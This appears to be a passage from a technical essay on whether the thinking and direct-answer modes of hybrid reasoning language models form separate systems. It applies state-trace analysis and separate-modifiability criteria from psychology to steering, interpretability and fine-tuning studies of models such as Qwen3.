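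The J-space meets part of the definition of a system. Researchers can change or suppress it while much of the model's other processing continues, but it can't run without that processing. It is a good candidate for a separate part if the network is described by directions rather than by neurons. If researchers could disable the other processing and keep the J-space running, that would strengthen the case based on directions but not the one based on neurons.

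Neither reading assigns the J-space to thinking mode. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ablating the J-space hurt Sonnet 4.5's performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace steps the model would otherwise have to hold internally. If so, a model depends more on its internal workspace when it answers at once than when it reasons at length. The division between deliberate and automatic processing would then exist within both modes of a hybrid model, and evidence for two systems within a forward pass would not show that the two modes are separate systems.

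## Whether one control variable explains the difference

If deliberate and automatic processing both occur within each mode, something else has to explain why a hybrid model writes thousands more tokens in one mode than in the other. The simplest possible explanation is that the control tag sets a single variable, such as the amount of reasoning, high or low. Finding such a variable may not be enough to show that the model is one system with an adjustable setting. Psychologists have a test for whether one variable is enough to explain a difference, and interpretability researchers have found directions in language models that behave somewhat like controls.

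### A line that never turns back

Bamber described state-trace analysis in 1979, and Newell and Dunn wrote an accessible introduction to it in 2008. Suppose a researcher measures a hybrid model's accuracy in direct-answer mode, $x$, and in thinking mode, $y$, under several conditions, such as easy and hard questions. If a single hidden variable $\theta$ determines both scores, then

$$x = f(\theta), \qquad y = g(\theta).$$

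The researcher assumes only that neither score falls as $\theta$ rises. She doesn't need to know what $\theta$ is or what shape $f$ and $g$ have.

Three conditions with direct-answer and thinking scores of (0.5, 0.6), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.8) fit a single variable, because the two scores rise together. A fourth condition at (0.8, 0.65) does not fit. Its direct-answer score is higher than the third condition's, so its $\theta$ must be higher too, and its thinking score should be at least 0.8. On a graph, the first three points lie on a rising line, and the fourth turns it back down. If one score rose with $\theta$ and the other fell, the line would slope down instead, but it still could not change direction. A double dissociation is informative for the same reason, but this test works with any kind of condition, not just lesions.

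Psychologists have more often compared the sizes of effects, which can be misleading. Suppose direct-answer accuracy is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and thinking accuracy is $1/(1+e^{-(\theta+2)})$. If harder questions lower $\theta$ from 1 to 0, direct-answer accuracy falls by 23 points, from 73 to 50 per cent, but thinking accuracy falls by only 7, from 95 to 88. Harder questions seem to affect mainly one mode, although $\theta$ controls both. Thinking accuracy changes less because it is close to its ceiling.

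In *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) reanalysed data from nine papers that Evans and Stanovich had cited as key evidence for two types of processing, and from 28 papers on category learning. Many of the effects in the nine papers and most of those in the category-learning papers disappeared under state-trace analysis. One of the experiments tested belief bias under time pressure. The bias was stronger in people who had to hurry, but they ranked the four kinds of argument in much the same order as people with plenty of time, so the points on the state-trace plot fell very close to a rising curve. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for two types of processing than Evans and Stanovich supposed, though it doesn't show that there is only one.

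A single variable can also explain differences that go in opposite directions. Langsford, Stephens and colleagues (2019), in *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, asked people to rate some sentences for overall acceptability and others for grammar alone. People were more lenient about one kind of sentence when they judged acceptability and about another kind when they judged grammar. A single factor could still account for both ratings, because if one rating is plotted against the other, a rising curve can run above the diagonal in one place and below it in another. The results would rule out such a curve only if two kinds of sentence ranked in opposite orders on the two ratings. Similarly, a hybrid model could do better with thinking on some questions and worse on others while one variable determined both scores.

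### Noise and the limits of the test

Noise in the measured scores can make a line appear to turn back. If each score in the worked example came from 100 questions, the fourth condition's lead of 0.1 in direct-answer mode would be only about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could easily have produced it. With 1,000 questions, the same lead would be more than 5 standard errors.

The usual test finds the set of points that best fits the data without ever reversing direction, and measures how badly it fits. It then simulates many experiments in which a single variable controls the results. The p-value is the proportion of these simulations that fit at least as badly as the real data. A small p-value counts against a single variable, but a large one may only mean that the experiment was too small. *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing* recommends Bayesian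 methods instead, because they compare the two hypotheses directly.

The test also tends to miss a second variable closely related to the first. When Langsford and colleagues simulated ratings that depended on two factors, the test usually detected both when their correlation was below 0.9, but often failed to when it was higher. This matters for hybrid models because a question that is easy in one mode is usually easy in the other.

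A researcher therefore has to vary at least two things, as *Interactions of working and long-term memory* explains. If she varied only difficulty, both scores would probably fall together whether one variable or several were at work. She would need a second manipulation that might affect the modes differently, such as a distracting passage in the prompt. She also has to defend the assumption that neither score changes direction as the hidden variable increases. If a little reasoning helps on some task but a lot hurts, one variable can produce a line that turns back.

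A single variable sometimes can't explain human data. In *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, people answered questions about what others think and feel. All three comparisons between kinds of question ruled out a single-variable explanation (p < 0.001).

### One measure of strength, two thresholds

*Are there two processes in reasoning?* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2018) shows what a variable in such a model might be. The study compared models of a task in which people judge valid and invalid arguments both inductively, by how plausible the conclusion is given the premises, and deductively, by whether it must be true. On a dual-process account, inductive judgements rely more on intuition and deductive ones more on deliberation. The study used one published data set, a database of earlier studies and a new experiment.

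Their models come from signal detection theory. In the simplest kind, a person senses how strong an argument is and accepts it if its strength exceeds a threshold. With $F$ as any increasing function, $s$ as the average strength of a kind of argument, and separate thresholds $c_I$ and $c_D$ for inductive and deductive judgements,

$$P(\text{accept, inductive}) = F(s - c_I), \qquad P(\text{accept, deductive}) = F(s - c_D).$$

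A plain state-trace plot can't test this model well. If a warning to be strict raised only $c_D$, deductive acceptance would fall while inductive acceptance stayed the same. The points would then move off the line even though people still sensed a single kind of strength. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes therefore used signed difference analysis to check for combinations of rises and falls that a model can't produce.

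Suppose that, from one condition to another, people making inductive judgements accept fewer valid arguments and more invalid ones. Both kinds of argument face the same threshold, so the gap in strength between them must have shrunk. Suppose also that, across the same two conditions, people making deductive judgements accept more valid arguments and fewer invalid ones, so the gap must have grown. The model above rules out this combination, however the thresholds change, because it has only one kind of strength and therefore one gap. If there were two kinds of strength, one gap could shrink while the other grew.

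Almost all testable models failed, including every one with two dimensions of strength. The only one to fit all three data sets had one dimension and two independent thresholds. *The dimensionality of reasoning* (Hayes, Stephens and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar conclusion from three further experiments. This is good evidence against the simpler two-process accounts of the task. But a model flexible enough to permit every combination of rises and falls can't be tested this way, so a more complicated two-process account could still be correct. Judging a ready-made argument is also a much smaller task than working through a long problem.

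### The token budget as a dial

For language models, the most obvious candidate for a control variable is the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a thinking mode as a setting of this limit. Some models offer two settings, others offer low, medium and high effort, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepts a number of tokens. Under this definition, thinking mode and direct-answer mode are two points on a scale.

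*Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) instead treats the modes as two separate alternatives. Its models choose a mode by beginning each response with one of two single-token tags, then continue in that mode. During reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for better responses, the reward for picking the right mode applies only to the tag, while the reward for quality applies to the whole response.

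Neither definition is evidence about the network's internal mechanisms, since a designer can give the same network either a continuous dial or a two-way switch. Direct-answer mode also doesn't correspond to zero on the dial. On AIME 2025, Qwen3.5-9B averaged about 12,800 tokens per problem in direct-answer mode, compared with 23,100 in thinking mode. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports that Qwen3-8B's direct answers to the 2024 problems were more than a third as long as its responses in thinking mode, and that thinking mode raised accuracy from 24 to 63 per cent.

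Ning and colleagues did not carry out a state-trace analysis, but their scores for Qwen3.5-9B allow a rough one:

| Benchmark | Direct-answer mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces (programming) | 32.8% | 23.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.9% | 21.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 53.0% | 54.5% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 53.3% | 70.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 86.8% | 85.0% |

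Thinking raised the AIME score by 16.7 points and lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 14.3, but these opposite changes don't necessarily mean that the modes rely on different abilities. A single variable, such as how easy each benchmark is for this model, could account for both modes' scores, because the two modes rank the benchmarks almost identically. The only reversal is between the two programming tests, which differ by 3.1 points in one mode and 1.9 in the other, well within the noise. The curve relating the two modes' scores has to rise almost vertically between GPQA and AIME, but AIME has only 30 problems, so its position is uncertain. Five benchmarks of very different difficulty are a weak test, though, because two related variables would probably produce the same ranking.

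The data give a clearer answer about whether the number of tokens is itself the control variable. Ning and colleagues also tried methods that start in direct-answer mode and switch to thinking when the model seems unsure. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-9B on LiveCodeBench, which has 167 problems:

| Method | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer mode | 5,000 | 35.9% |
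| A prompt that lets the model decide how much to reason | 11,700 | 29.9% |
| Thinking mode | 16,100 | 21.6% |
| Switch to thinking after words such as "wait" | 17,200 | 37.1% |
| Switch to thinking when the next token is uncertain | 20,800 | 43.1% |

Thinking mode and the method that responds to words such as "wait" used nearly the same number of tokens, but their scores differed by 15.5 points, or 26 problems. Average length alone therefore does not determine accuracy, which also depends on how the model uses its tokens and perhaps on whether it has already attempted a direct answer. A defender of a single control variable could reply that the real variable is inside the network and that length is only a crude measure of it.

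### A direction between recall and reasoning

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied an internal variable of this sort in models from the LLaMA3, Gemma2, Mistral and OLMo2 families, with 7 to 9 billion weights. They collected questions that mainly require reasoning, such as school mathematics problems, and questions that mainly require memory, such as trivia. For MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, GPT-4o scored each question from 0 for pure recall to 1 for pure reasoning, and they put questions above 0.5 in the reasoning group.

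At each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the question and took the difference between the groups:

$$r = \bar h_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar h_{\text{memory}}.$$

A new question's position along $r$ then indicates which group it resembles. In the middle layers, most reasoning questions fell on one side and most memory questions on the other, across different languages and formats. The positions also formed a continuum, and questions that GPT-4o had scored higher tended to lie further along $r$, with rank correlations of 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Programming problems, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

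Subtracting one average from the other would have produced a single direction whatever the network was like. Three groups of questions could have given two independent directions. Finding a single direction is therefore partly a result of the method, and evidence that it acts as a control has to come from intervening on it.

Hong and colleagues added $\alpha r$ to the activations, with a positive $\alpha$ for the reasoning tests and a negative one for the memory tests. Gemma2-9B's accuracy rose from 29.2 to 44.7 per cent on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro and from 37.5 to 50.1 on the memory half. Gains on GSM8K were much smaller, between 0.8 and 4.1 points across the four base models. These results are weaker evidence for a natural control than they appear, because the researchers chose the sign for each test and tuned the size of $\alpha$ on similar questions. The results table also compares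 steered models only with unsteered ones, so it doesn't show how much a random direction would have helped with the same tuning.

A more informative experiment varied $\alpha$ and applied the same values to different tests. One test was GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and other details in GSM8K problems so that a model can't rely on memorised answers. As $\alpha$ rose from zero, accuracy improved on both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. As $\alpha$ fell below zero, accuracy dropped more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, but improved on the memory half of MMLU-Pro. A variable like this, which helps reasoning when raised and recall when lowered, could produce a double dissociation without separate systems for the two.

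None of these models was a hybrid, and the questions had short answers. Hong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the direction would help with extended reasoning. They compared different kinds of question, whereas comparing modes means asking the same question under different instructions. A model might recall trivia after a long think block or solve a small equation immediately, so the differences found in the two comparisons could depend on different variables.

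### A direction that moves during training

If the direction is a control built into the network, it should still work after moderate further training. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained further on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 trivia questions matched for length. In the original model, a single direction separated the problems from the questions with 99.75 per cent accuracy, and a classifier that used all 1,024 dimensions did no better.

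After the training, one direction still separated the groups almost perfectly, but that direction had changed. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 across layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. Unrelated directions would be close to perpendicular, so the two were still somewhat related. But steering along the old direction would mostly push in directions other than the new one.

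Nabi also found that a classifier given only the words in each question was right 96 per cent of the time. As with Sahoo and colleagues' probe, the separation may reflect differences between the data sets rather than in how the network finds its answers, and Nabi does not claim otherwise. Nabi also tested only one small model and did not control the history of its trained version. The result still shows that a network can keep a distinction while changing the direction that represents it, so the "single direction" is at best specific to one set of weights.

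### Steering a base model to reason

Hong and colleagues found similar directions in most base models, which have had only their initial training, and in the versions trained further to follow instructions. The basic machinery for reasoning may therefore exist before a model learns to reason at length. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to steer base models into reasoning without changing their weights.

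They first looked for the kinds of step that a reasoning model takes, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the averages, which sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they then trained a steering vector so that adding it to the base model would make that model's next token more like the reasoning model's.

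Venhoff and colleagues then ran the two models together on new problems. The base model wrote the text, and the reasoning model processed the same text. The software intervened only when the two models predicted different next tokens. It then used the reasoning model's activations to choose a category and added that category's vector to the base model's activations, with a small auxiliary network setting the strength. Venhoff and colleagues call this pair a hybrid model, but it is different from a single model with two modes.

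They measured success by how much of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model the steering closed:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{steered}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy. Four of the nine reasoning models had learned by reinforcement learning alone. Four had learned by distillation, which means imitating another model's written reasoning, in this case DeepSeek's R1. QwQ-32B had learned by both methods. These are some of the results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems:

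| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
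| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering recovered about 76 per cent of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning and about 8 per cent for the distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11 per cent for the distilled models, but that figure averages only two of the benchmarks. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, whereas distillation teaches it new ones.

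If a single control, such as a general tendency to reason more, were enough, it would hardly matter which category's vector the software added. But when the researchers picked the categories at random in two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the share recovered fell from about 77 per cent to between 20 and 28 per cent. Most of the gain therefore depended on choosing the right kind of step, though the rest may come from something the vectors have in common. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Timing also mattered, especially in the smaller pair, where steering at random positions did harm too. The difference between these base models and their reasoning counterparts therefore seems to involve several controls and a procedure for using them.

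### How much the steered model does by itself

The main weakness of this experiment is that the reasoning model takes part throughout. It determines where to steer and in which direction, so the base model never has to organise a solution alone. Venhoff and colleagues reply that the steering is too sparse to pass on answers, since it affected only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens in the reinforcement-learning pairs. But even 15 steered tokens, with 15 categories to choose from, could carry nearly 60 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10. However, they trained the vectors to bring about general kinds of step, and it is hard to see how these would convey a number. The more realistic concern is that the reasoning model supplies the plan.

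The figures for distillation may be low because distilled models learned new kinds of step, as Venhoff and colleagues believe, or because the method failed to find vectors for steps the base model could already take. Larger distilled models recovered more, which fits the idea that larger base models already know more of these steps. The categories also lean towards mathematics, and all three tests were mathematical.

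The result compares two sets of weights rather than two modes of one set, so it is uncertain how far it applies to hybrid models. Some hybrid models may resemble the distilled group. The models in *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models*, for example, first learned thinking mode from examples written by R1 and then went through reinforcement learning. If Venhoff and colleagues are right about distillation, such a model could have learned steps in thinking mode that its base model lacked. Direct-answer mode might also use those steps, or it might never use them, and the steering experiment can't distinguish these cases.

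Ning and colleagues found a similar distinction between knowing how and knowing when. They used several methods to train Qwen3.5-9B to choose how much to reason. Accuracy stayed within one or two points, while token use fell by 12 to 65 per cent. They infer that the training mainly taught the model when to skip reasoning.

Researchers can also control the length of reasoning without finding any control inside the network. Venhoff and colleagues describe Budget Guidance, a 2025 method that adjusts the probabilities of the model's next tokens to meet a target length. In tests by Ning and colleagues, it gave Qwen3.5-9B a MATH500 score of 87.8 per cent, the highest among the methods compared. Being able to steer length therefore doesn't imply that the network has its own variable for it.

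### Counting controls and counting systems

Suppose someone did find a single variable that accounted for every difference between the modes. One switch can still select between two separate mechanisms. Path-Lock Expert, where a tag selects one of two sets of MLP weights, is a hybrid model of this kind. The control can even be continuous. Let $D$ and $R$ be two networks with no weights in common, and let a setting $s$ between 0 and 1 determine how often $R$ answers instead of $D$. If $D$ gets 90 per cent of recall questions and 20 per cent of proofs right, and $R$ gets 50 and 80 per cent, the combined scores are

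$$\text{recall} = 0.9(1-s) + 0.5s, \qquad \text{proofs} = 0.2(1-s) + 0.8s.$$

As $s$ rises from 0 to 1, the scores move in a straight line from (0.9, 0.2) through (0.7, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.8). State-trace analysis would correctly find one variable, even though there are two systems.

Damaging $R$ would push the scores off this line, but so could damaging a single network that did both jobs, because the damage would be a second variable in addition to the dial's setting. A researcher would still need to find a selective lesion, meaning damage to one part that mainly affects the scores at one end of the dial.

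Having several control variables doesn't show that there are several systems either, because one mechanism can have several independent settings. A single camera, for example, has separate settings for aperture and shutter speed. In the model that Stephens, Dunn and Hayes favour, people sense only one kind of strength, but two thresholds can move separately. Venhoff and colleagues could steer a base model along as many as 15 vectors, but that is a poor reason to conclude that it contains 15 systems.

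Finding a single control variable should change the odds very little under the formula used to assess Mugg's argument, because both views predict that finding about equally well. One system needs a setting to produce two modes, and two systems need a switch to select which one produces the output.

Intermediate settings may be more informative. Given half the usual budget, a model with two mechanisms and a switch might answer some questions briefly and others at full length, whereas a model with one adjustable mechanism might reason for a moderate time on nearly all of them. Both patterns could produce the same average token count, so a researcher would have to look at the lengths of individual answers to questions of similar difficulty, with no hard limit that cuts the reasoning short. Two clear clusters of lengths would be only modest evidence for two systems, because a single mechanism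 with a stopping threshold could also produce them.

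## Whether the two modes can be trained and changed separately

Developers often train a hybrid model further to improve one of its modes. If thinking mode and direct-answer mode run on separate systems, this training should be able to change one without changing the other. If they are two settings of one system, changing one will usually affect the other. Psychologists use the same reasoning to distinguish mental processes that they can't physically separate.

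### Changing one process and not the other

Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, counts two parts of a process as modules only if each can be changed without changing the other. The evidence for this is a pair of factors, each of which changes a different part and leaves the other alone. Suppose people have to detect a faint light. A brighter light should change how well they can see it, and a payment for every correct "yes" should change how readily they say "yes". If brightness affects only sensing and payment affects only deciding, the two parts are separately modifiable.

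Experimenters can observe the parts only through measures. A pure measure reflects one part, while a composite measure reflects several. To interpret a composite measure, the experimenter usually has to know how the parts' contributions combine. Reaction time, for example, may be the sum of the times that two stages take. If one factor adds 50 milliseconds to the first stage and another adds 30 to the second, both together should add 80. A hybrid model's accuracy in one mode is a composite measure whose contributions combine in a way nobody knows, since a correct answer also depends on skills that both modes need, such as understanding the question.

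Sternberg adds that the selectivity has to be general, so G must leave A alone whatever the level of F. A small example shows why. Suppose a model has a single ability, $\theta$, which starts at 0, and two batches of training data, F and G, each raise it by 1. The model's scores on an easy test and a hard test are

$$\text{easy} = \min(\theta, 1), \qquad \text{hard} = \max(\theta - 1, 0).$$

If a developer adds F first, $\theta$ rises to 1 and only the easy score improves. If she then adds G, $\theta$ rises to 2 and only the hard score improves, so the batches seem to have changed two different parts. But if she adds G without F, the easy score improves, which shows that G's effect is not specific to the hard score.

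*How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on a later paper by Sternberg, points out that Sternberg works out which data to expect if there are modules, whereas experimenters often want to know whether their data distinguish several modules from one. The most useful patterns of data differ between these two purposes.

Even if training could change each mode of a hybrid model without affecting the other, the modes might not be distinct systems. A single mechanism could learn a rule that applies only after the direct-answer tag, such as "stop early", and training could then adjust that rule alone. Being able to change only one of the modes independently is even weaker evidence. Suppose a calculator computes every sine in radians and first converts degrees by multiplying by $\pi/180$. Changing that factor would alter only the results for angles in degrees, but changing the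 sine routine would alter the results in both modes, because no part of the calculator is used only for radians.

### How much the modes share by design

Designers decide how many weights the modes share, and this limits what training can change separately. In Qwen3, the modes share all their weights, and the user picks the mode. In *Native Hybrid Thinking Models*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the model decide from the question whether to think. They first fine-tune the model, then use reinforcement learning to teach it the choice. Choosing a mode is then a third ability that developers could try to change separately, since a model might get better at choosing without getting better in either mode.

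At the other extreme, the modes are separate models. Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026), in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, mention efforts to switch between models for simple and complex questions. A developer can then retrain one model without changing the other because they are stored in separate files, but this doesn't show that the two models work differently.

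After the hybrid Qwen3-4B, the Qwen team released Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a separate model with no thinking mode. Tests in *Path-Lock Expert* show that it still reasons at length on hard problems. On AIME 2024 it averaged 9,932 tokens and solved 63.3 per cent of the problems, about as many as the hybrid model solved in thinking mode. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond it wrote only 445 tokens. Removing thinking mode therefore removed the think block but not the extended reasoning, which this model seems to use or skip depending on the question.

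| Design | Weights that both modes use | Who picks the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | All | The user |
| *Native Hybrid Thinking Models* | All | The model |
| *Path-Lock Expert* | All except the MLPs | The user |
| Separate models | None | The user or a router |

### How each mode's training affects the other

Cao and colleagues tested whether training on direct answers changes thinking mode. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,500 Olympiad-level problems with long written reasoning and on between 375 and 6,000 school problems from GSM8K with short solutions. They trained with the reasoning first, with the direct answers first, and with the two interleaved. They tested each mode on 375 new problems of the kind it was trained on.

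More direct-answer training made thinking mode less accurate. Averaged over the three orders, its accuracy fell from 22.4 per cent with 375 direct examples to 19.9 per cent with 6,000. The difference is only about nine problems, but accuracy fell in all three orders. Nearly all of the fall came between 750 and 1,500 direct examples, and accuracy then stayed roughly level. Thinking-mode answers also got shorter, from about 7,000 to 5,700 on the study's measure of length, which may be tokens or characters.

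This counts against separate modifiability, though less strongly than it seems. The direct examples were all easy and the reasoning examples were all hard, so training on easy problems may have caused the damage, regardless of the tag. Adding easy problems with written reasoning would have tested this. The researchers also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. These additions have little capacity, so the two modes may have had to share changes that full training would have kept separate.

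Cao and colleagues also found that settings with higher direct-answer accuracy tended to have lower thinking accuracy ($r = -0.58$), and they infer an inherent tension between the modes. But they always used the same 1,500 reasoning examples, so their experiment can't show how more reasoning data would affect direct answers.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* supplies that half of the test. The researchers trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with no thinking mode, on 80,000 examples each. One version saw only reasoning, one saw only direct answers, and the third saw a mixture in a ratio of 5 to 4. On MATH500 the results were:

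| Trained on | Thinking accuracy | Thinking tokens | Direct accuracy | Direct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 86.7% | 4,341 | – | – |
| Direct answers only | – | – | 53.1% | 430 |
| Mixture | 86.1% | 4,539 | 77.4% | 2,971 |

Here thinking mode hardly changed when direct answers replaced nearly half of its training examples. But direct-answer mode gave answers seven times as long when training also included reasoning examples. Across the whole test, those answers contained 64,622 words such as "wait" and "hmm", compared with none in the version trained only on direct answers.

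The vulnerable mode therefore differed between the two experiments. This may be because Cao and colleagues adjusted a model that already had both modes, while the other team created the modes from scratch with far more data. Neither experiment showed that both modes could change independently, which Sternberg requires.

The spillover was also uneven. On AIME 2024, the same mixed model's direct answers averaged 854 tokens and contained only one such word in total. If reasoning had simply taken over direct-answer mode, it should have appeared in these answers too, since the problems are harder.

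### Four ways to reduce reasoning leakage

The long direct answers in this experiment are an extreme case of reasoning leakage. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* identifies four changes to training that reduce it:

- **More data.** The researchers compared training sets of 20,000 to 140,000 examples. Direct answers were shortest with the largest set, averaging 776 tokens on MATH500.
- **Different questions for each mode.** Direct answers were shorter when the reasoning examples and the direct examples came from different questions. With 40,000 examples, accuracy differed by only about one point in either mode.
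- **A larger share of direct examples.** A moderate increase shortened direct answers and had little effect on accuracy.
- **Two phases.** The model trained first on reasoning alone and then on both kinds. With 20,000 examples, direct answers averaged 870 tokens on MATH500, compared with 2,214 when the model saw both kinds from the start.

The team's final recipe used two training phases and 140,000 examples. It used the same questions for both modes because using each question only once would have shrunk the data set. Compared with training on 80,000 mixed examples, the recipe cut the average direct answer on MATH500 from 1,085 tokens to 585, and the number of words such as "wait" from 5,917 to 522. A second evaluation counted 1,535 of these words, about a quarter of the original number. Accuracy in thinking mode barely changed, from 85.9 per cent to 86.8.

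This is the clearest case of a training change that affects one mode but not the other. On MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, the recipe lowered direct-answer accuracy from 81.0 to 60.6 per cent, while thinking accuracy stayed at 84.7 per cent. Leaked reasoning had probably been producing many of the correct direct answers before the change. The researchers' claim that the recipe maintains accuracy in both modes therefore holds for MATH500 but not for MMLU-STEM.

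They suggest that long reasoning examples dominate mixed training. A rough calculation shows how large the imbalance could be. If the training examples were as long as the specialised models' answers on MATH500, a mixture of 5 to 4 would take

$$\frac{5 \times 4{,}341}{5 \times 4{,}341 + 4 \times 430} \approx 93\%$$

of its tokens from reasoning. On their account, two phases help because the model first learns how to reason and then only has to learn when. Venhoff and colleagues drew a similar distinction from steering base models. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested this explanation.

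The measured amount of leakage also depends on how leakage is defined. Another language model, which the team used to judge the answers, found reasoning in 92 to 100 per cent of Qwen3's direct answers, although many of them contained no word such as "wait". The judge counted worked solutions as leakage, while the word count did not. The paper's example problem also begins with an instruction to reason step by step, so the prompt contains two conflicting instructions, and some apparent leakage may be the model following one of them.

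### Giving each mode its own feed-forward blocks

The same research group then tried to prevent leakage with *Path-Lock Expert*, the design that gives each mode its own copy of every MLP. The last control tag in the prompt determines which copies run in every layer and for every token of the response, so routing doesn't have to be learned.

In the notation used earlier for a layer, with $r$ as the mode, the second addition becomes

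$$x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}_r(x').$$

The benefit should come during training. The gradient of a mode's loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_D$ and $g_T$ be the gradients for direct answers and thinking, $\pi_D$ and $\pi_T$ the modes' shares of the examples, and $\eta$ the size of the training step. If both modes use the same MLPs, one step changes the direct-answer loss by about

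$$-\eta\,\big(\pi_D \lVert g_D\rVert^2 + \pi_T\, g_D\!\cdot g_T\big).$$

Suppose the shares are equal, $g_D$ has length 1, $g_T$ has length 5 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.3. The dot product is then −1.5, and the direct-answer loss rises by $0.25\,\eta$ because the larger gradient from thinking outweighs the gradient from direct answers. With separate MLPs, a thinking example never changes the direct-answer copies, so the second term disappears for those weights. The conflict can still arise in the shared attention heads.

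This is Sherry and Schacter's functional incompatibility at the scale of a single training step. The formula shows when the modes would interfere, but someone would have to measure their gradients to find out whether they conflict in a model like Qwen3.

The main comparison started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One version kept a single MLP per layer and used the earlier two-phase recipe, and the other had two. Their results in direct-answer mode were:

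| Benchmark | Accuracy, one MLP | Accuracy, two MLPs | Tokens, one MLP | Tokens, two MLPs | Reflective words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 35.3% | 44.7% | 8,665 | 4,101 | 6.01 → 0.35 |
| MATH500 | 83.3% | 82.4% | 1,040 | 702 | 0.15 → 0.05 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 46.0% | 45.9% | 2,514 | 736 | 5.34 → 0.23 |
| MMLU-STEM | 86.7% | 86.6% | 264 | 180 | 0.06 → 0.02 |

The split made direct answers shorter on all four tests and removed most of the reflective words. It raised their accuracy only on AIME, by 9.3 points, or about three problems out of 30. Thinking accuracy on AIME was 60.0 per cent with one MLP and 61.3 per cent with two. In direct-answer mode, both versions did much worse than the model they started from, which had solved 63.3 per cent of the AIME problems.

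The gains look larger for Qwen2.5-7B, whose direct-answer accuracy on MMLU-STEM rose from 59.4 to 92.2 per cent. However, the baseline's scores and answer lengths on MATH500 and MMLU-STEM match those of the recipe in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, which used a different set of reasoning problems, so the gains may reflect a change of data as well as architecture.

### When only the direct answers change

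An average of 4,101 tokens is long for a direct answer, and another experiment suggests that the model needed that length to be accurate. The researchers used a stronger model to rewrite the direct examples as concise answers with no reasoning, then retrained a version of Qwen3-4B with two MLPs on them. They wanted to rule out that the direct answers had improved by imitating the larger model that wrote the original examples. Direct-answer accuracy fell from 40.0 to 3.3 per cent on AIME and from 80.8 to 64.3 per cent on MATH500. The drop shows that the original direct-answer mode owed much of its accuracy to worked steps. It had learned to write solutions with few signs of hesitation, but those solutions still contained reasoning.

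The experiment also tests whether the modes can be changed separately, since it altered the examples for one mode. Thinking accuracy fell too, from 94.8 to 91.0 per cent on MATH500 and from 60.0 to 53.3 per cent on AIME. The direct examples can't have changed the thinking MLPs directly, so if nothing else differed between the runs, they must have affected thinking through the weights that both modes use. The AIME difference is only two problems and could easily be chance. The MATH500 difference is 19 problems out of 500, which is harder to attribute to chance, but confirming it would take repeated training runs.

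### What the additional weights contribute

A model with two MLPs per layer has about 1.67 times as many weights as the original, although it uses no more weights than the original for any one response. Its advantage could therefore come from the extra weights rather than from dividing them by mode.

The researchers address this by training two specialists from the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, one only on reasoning and one only on direct answers. The version with two MLPs performed about as well as the pair. On MATH500 it scored 82.4 per cent in thinking mode and 64.5 in direct-answer mode, while the specialists scored 80.5 and 64.3. On AIME it scored slightly below both, with 21.3 and 3.3 per cent against 22.0 and 4.7. This suggests that the modes can share attention heads with little loss of accuracy. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the split from the effect of size, because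 the two specialists together have even more weights than the two-MLP version.

The researchers also confirmed that, before any fine-tuning, the version with two MLPs gives exactly the same output as the original. This had to be true because both MLPs begin as copies, and it doesn't show what the additional weights do after training.

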